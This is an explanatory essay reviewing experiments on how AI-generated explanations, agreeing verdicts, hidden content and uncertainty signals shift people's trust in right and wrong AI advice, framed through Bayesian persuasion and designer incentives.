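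*Implied accuracy* is how accurate a rational student would have to think the AI was to change her mind as much as the real student did. A student who gives a drug a 30% chance of being right at first, and 85% after the AI recommends it, is acting as if the AI were right about 77% of the time. The AI was actually right 73% of the time, so she should have raised her estimate only to about 82%.

Explanations did the most harm when students had favoured the right drug and the AI then recommended a wrong one. These students ended up giving the right drug 21.3% of the time with an explanation and 35.7% without. Explanations helped most when students had started with a wrong answer and the AI gave right advice. These students gave the right drug 88.4% of the time with an explanation and 74.6% without.

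### Pooling that nobody designed

Explanations cannot raise a rational user's average trust in an AI if she already knows what its explanations are like, just as the judge's posteriors must average out to her prior. If they make her trust right advice more, they must make her trust wrong advice less. The students trusted both right and wrong advice more when they saw explanations. Some may have expected worse reasoning from an AI, which would make their added trust reasonable, but it would not be reasonable for a user who knew GPT-4o well.

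Khanna and colleagues trace the effect to how language models write. A model produces its explanation from the case and its own conclusion, so the reasoning for a wrong conclusion can be as fluent as the reasoning for a right one. This fluency makes right and wrong advice hard to tell apart, although no designer intended it.

GPT-4o's own confidence would have done little to help a designer distinguish doubtful cases from clear ones. When its confidence was above 85%, as it was in 52% of cases, the AI was right 74.4% of the time, only one percentage point above its average.

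If right and wrong advice come with equally convincing explanations, a rational user should ignore the explanations. Say that nine in ten right recommendations have a convincing explanation, and so do nine in ten wrong ones. The chance that a recommendation with a convincing explanation is right is then

0.734 × 0.9 / (0.734 × 0.9 + 0.266 × 0.9) = 0.734

which is what it was before she read anything. Khanna and colleagues assume this equal fluency and did not measure it. Some explanations probably did teach students something, such as a drug's effect on triglycerides. But if students had mainly been learning which advice to trust, their trust in wrong advice should have fallen.

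### Persuasion without a threshold

The students accepted more often simply because the explanations were fluent, and a designer can supply a fluent explanation in every case. This is not Bayesian persuasion, because a rational user would stop accepting if the designer used the convincing explanation too often.

Averaged over right and wrong advice, the students updated as if the AI were right 82% of the time without explanations and 86% of the time with them. Suppose a user in the running example misjudges the AI in the same way and gets 85% of cases right on her own. The designer shows a fluent explanation in all 100 cases. Only 74 of the recommendations are right, so a rational user would reject them all. This user thinks the advice is 86% accurate, so she accepts it every time and gets 74 cases right. Without explanations, she would have thought it was 82% accurate, rejected it every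 time, and gotten 85 right.

The user still has an acceptance threshold, but it no longer limits how many doubtful cases the designer can pool with clear ones, because her trust doesn't depend on how many there are. For the same reason, the designer doesn't need to commit to an explanation policy in advance. A company could find the most persuasive style by testing which explanations users accept most often, without knowing anything about Bayesian persuasion.

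Users might learn from experience to rely less on the advice if they noticed how often it failed. Khanna and colleagues point out that doctors often cannot learn this way because the true diagnosis stays uncertain.

### How much the explanations added

Most of the students' excess trust was there without explanations. Students who saw no explanations treated the AI as about 82% accurate, and explanations added about four points. Khanna and colleagues had told students only that the AI's accuracy was above 70%, so a guess of 82% was consistent with what they knew. The comparison between students with and without explanations is stronger evidence than the comparison with 73%, because both groups had the same instructions and students were randomly assigned to them.

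The gain of 6.3 points may be somewhat too high. When the AI was right, students who got explanations changed the probability they gave to its drug by an average of only 2.3 points more than students who didn't. One possible reason for the gap is that the students who got explanations started closer to the right answer.

Khanna and colleagues also conclude that explanations made students worse at telling right advice from wrong, because explanations increased the change in students' beliefs more when the advice was wrong. This is weak evidence, since even a rational student changes her mind more after wrong advice. Wrong advice more often contradicts what she already thinks, which leaves more room for an explanation to move her. The gap in implied accuracy between right and wrong advice was about 8 points without explanations and 9 with them. The explanations seem to have increased trust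 in both right and wrong advice, without much effect on students' ability to tell them apart.

### Used-car buyers and wrong advice

An experiment on used-car prices seems at first to contradict Khanna and colleagues' finding of harm. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people in Germany and Austria, all with some experience of buying or evaluating used cars, whether the prices in listings were reasonable or too high. Each participant saw 16 listings with advice from GPT-5.1, which was correct for 12 listings and wrong for four. Half of the participants also got explanations of one or two sentences.

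With explanations, people followed 74.6% of correct advice, up from 69.9% without them. They overrode 37.7% of wrong advice, down only slightly from 40.0%, and that drop could easily be due to chance. Overall, explanations made people right about 3 percentage points more often.

The results of the two experiments are compatible. Each car buyer saw only four wrong recommendations, so the estimated effect on overriding is imprecise. Its confidence interval runs roughly from a loss of 8 points to a gain of 4, and a loss as large as the one among the medical students falls well within it. Mishra and colleagues also found no sign that explanations affected people's willingness to follow right and wrong advice differently. They warn against taking the higher accuracy as evidence that people got better at telling right advice from wrong, since people who more often follow an adviser that is right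 75% of the time will usually be more accurate anyway.

Differences in design could still have made harm easier to see among the students. A student who raised her probability for a wrong drug from 60% to 80% lost accuracy, while a car buyer whose belief changed as much would have made the same choice. The students also read longer explanations, and many could not check the reasoning, whereas the car buyers could look at the photographs and specifications. However, only the students' pay depended on accuracy, which should have made them more careful. The finer measure of the students' beliefs and the small number of wrong recommendations per car buyer seem the most likely reasons for the difference, but neither experiment was designed to test this.

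Car buyers who saw only the recommendation were right 61.8% of the time. They would have been right 75% of the time if they had accepted every recommendation. Across all conditions, people overrode the advice in 30.5% of cases, and about two thirds of those overrides were mistakes. Most participants were therefore probably like the user with a threshold of 0.70, who should accept every recommendation even if she cannot tell the cases apart. Explanations brought their behavior closer to a rational user's, but for a reason that would not sway a rational user. The same influence would harm someone who judged prices better than the AI.

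### When agreement looks like proof

Mishra and colleagues also tested a cue they knew was uninformative. Some participants saw two further verdicts from GPT-5.1, one based only on the photographs and the other only on the specifications. The researchers chose the listings so that the overall advice was right 75% of the time whether or not these two verdicts agreed.

| | Overall advice only | Separate verdicts shown as well |
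|---|---|---|
| Verdicts agree: right advice followed | 70.8% | 80.0% |
| Verdicts agree: wrong advice overridden | 37.5% | 25.0% |
| Verdicts disagree: right advice followed | 68.8% | 69.4% |
| Verdicts disagree: wrong advice overridden | 46.2% | 46.7% |

When people could see that the verdicts agreed, they followed the overall advice more often, whether or not it was right. Seeing the verdicts disagree made almost no difference. People may have been used to treating agreement as good evidence, which it often is when the sources are independent. Here, both verdicts came from the same model, which could make the same mistake twice.

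A designer could exploit this by showing the separate verdicts only when they agree. A sophisticated user would infer a conflict when the verdicts were missing, but a naive one would notice nothing unusual. Mishra and colleagues suggest considering the opposite policy of showing the verdicts only when they disagree and telling people what disagreement means for the AI's reliability. They add that this would help only if disagreement predicted errors.

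### Whether people check

An explanation can also affect how closely the user examines the case. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) had 208 online workers evaluate an AI system's verdicts on factual claims. For each verdict, participants could use it or call for more research, and could open the two documents on which the AI had based it. Participants named these documents as their most useful source of information whether the AI was right or wrong, but opened the documents less often when they also had a written explanation.

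Participants turned to the documents when an explanation seemed inadequate or flawed. This protects users from bad explanations, but not from a fluent explanation of a wrong verdict. Even a little extra information helps a user who is only just willing to accept the AI's verdict, so an explanation that discourages checking can do harm even if she doesn't find it very convincing.

The time available may also affect how people respond to AI explanations. In early trials without a time limit, Warren and colleagues found that people concentrated on the documents and neglected the AI's verdicts and explanations. They then limited people to five minutes per claim and asked them whether to use the AI's verdict, rather than whether the claim was true. Participants in the main experiment were therefore under some pressure to rely on the AI.

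An AI's reasons can help people catch its mistakes when flaws in those reasons are visible. ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) describes research on loan evaluators who worked with an algorithm. The evaluators were more likely to disagree with the algorithm when its rationale seemed inconsistent, and those disagreements were much more likely to improve the decision. Too much disagreement made decisions worse. In that setting, the rationale gave evaluators some information about whether the recommendation was right, and they would lose that information if a designer made every rationale look consistent.

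### Hiding doubtful content

Designers can also remove doubtful content before users see it. Do and Geyer (2025) tested this in *Hide or Highlight* with 148 of their colleagues at IBM. The participants read short biographies written by ChatGPT and judged whether a statement about each subject was correct. They could consult the subject's Wikipedia page. Other people had already marked 43% of the facts in the biographies as false.

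| Display | Trust in the system, out of 5 | Statements judged correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Original text | 3.22 | 78% |
| False parts highlighted | 3.23 | 66% |
| True parts highlighted | 3.31 | 78% |
| False parts removed, with a mark in their place | 3.87 | 86% |
| False parts made vague | 3.87 | 90% |

Removing the false parts or making them vague raised trust compared with every other display. Both did clearly better on the judgments than highlighting the false parts, but their advantage over the original text could be due to chance. People's stated intention to use the system did not differ reliably.

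The extra trust was justified here, because the hidden material was false and the remaining text was more accurate. Removing material but leaving a visible mark is also close to full disclosure, because the reader can see from the mark, as from the weak explanation, that the AI was unsure of something. The vague version is closer to pooling, because a reader who sees "in the 1950s" instead of "in 1950" in a biography cannot tell whether the AI was unsure of the year or just being brief.

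Do and Geyer relied on people's judgments of which facts were false and corrected the vague wording by hand. A real product would have to estimate which parts were doubtful and would sometimes be wrong. They leave open whether users could still judge the product's accuracy when its estimates were unreliable. Highlighting the false parts earned no more trust than leaving them unmarked, which suggests why a designer might prefer to hide doubt rather than mark it.

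Khanna and colleagues propose hiding some explanations instead of facts, either by explaining only recommendations in which the AI's confidence is above 85% or by giving explanations only to people who do less well on their own. They estimate that these policies would raise accuracy by 4.4 and 4.7 points respectively, compared with 3.3 for explaining everything. But each estimate covers only the cases or people that would get explanations, about half of the total. Averaged over all cases or people, either gain is a little over 2 points, less than the 3.3 from explaining everything.

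Explaining only the confident cases could do better than this if users learned the rule, because they could then infer from a missing explanation that a case was doubtful. But this would have helped very little with GPT-4o, which was right almost as often when its confidence was lower.

### What happens when users learn the odds

In an experiment by Khanna and colleagues, students corrected the AI's mistakes more often when they saw its uncertainty, but less often when it explained its choice. Half the students saw the AI's top two drugs with probabilities, such as 70% and 30%, and the other half saw a single choice. When the AI's first choice was wrong and there was no explanation, students gave the right drug 18.2% of the time if they saw probabilities and 10.4% if they didn't. With explanations, the figures fell to 11.6% and 7.3%.

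The probabilities don't seem to have protected students from persuasive explanations. The loss from explanations was 6.6 points when the advice came with probabilities and 3.1 points when it didn't. Khanna and colleagues infer that explanations do more harm when advice includes probabilities, but this is less certain, because the difference between the two losses is only about one standard error. Part of the benefit of the probabilities may also have come from the second drug on the list, which was sometimes the right one.

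Uncertainty signals may work better if users have a reason to act on them. In *Position: Uncertainty is a Strategic Signal in Human–AI Decision Making*, Doula and colleagues (2026) treat advice as a repeated game in which the user can accept an answer or verify it, and the interface attaches consequences to how the user responds to uncertainty. In an early pilot with 180 participants, this design increased checking and sharply reduced blind acceptance of wrong answers. Arghal and colleagues note that the underlying model assumes a fixed rule for what the AI signals, so it doesn't cover a designer who chooses the signals to win acceptance.

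*When Life Gives You AI* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) found that disclosure about whole AI systems also changed behaviour. Participants faced a simulated market of ten AI systems, some of which were "lemons", low-quality systems that looked like the others. In each round, they could make a decision themselves or delegate it to a system of their choice. With no information about quality, participants used AI too little when lemons were rare and too much when lemons were common.

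Some participants could see each system's accuracy but not the quality of its data, which also affected its performance. They avoided many of the low-quality systems, or "lemons", and their decisions improved enough to offset a doubling in the number of lemons. The accuracy scores changed which systems they relied on but not how often they delegated overall, whereas the explanations given to the students and car buyers mainly changed how much advice they accepted.

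Even people who could see both accuracy and data quality used AI less than they should have. They avoided the low-quality systems, but delegated only about 58% of their decisions to systems that were right 90% of the time. Erlei and colleagues put the loss at around 20% compared with delegating everything, and suggest risk aversion as one possible cause.

Real users can therefore accept explanations less often than a rational user would, as well as more often. If users in the running example accepted only 58% of the clear cases under full disclosure, the designer would get 23 acceptances per 100 cases instead of 40. A designer paid for acceptance would then have even less reason to choose full disclosure.

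The evidence here on students, car buyers, online workers and IBM staff all comes from controlled experiments, not from observing people use a deployed product. Khanna and colleagues call for replication in the field and think doctors short of time may be easier to sway than the students they tested. Company records of acceptance, such as those GitHub keeps for Copilot, could help only if they also included which suggestions were right and what users would have done without them.
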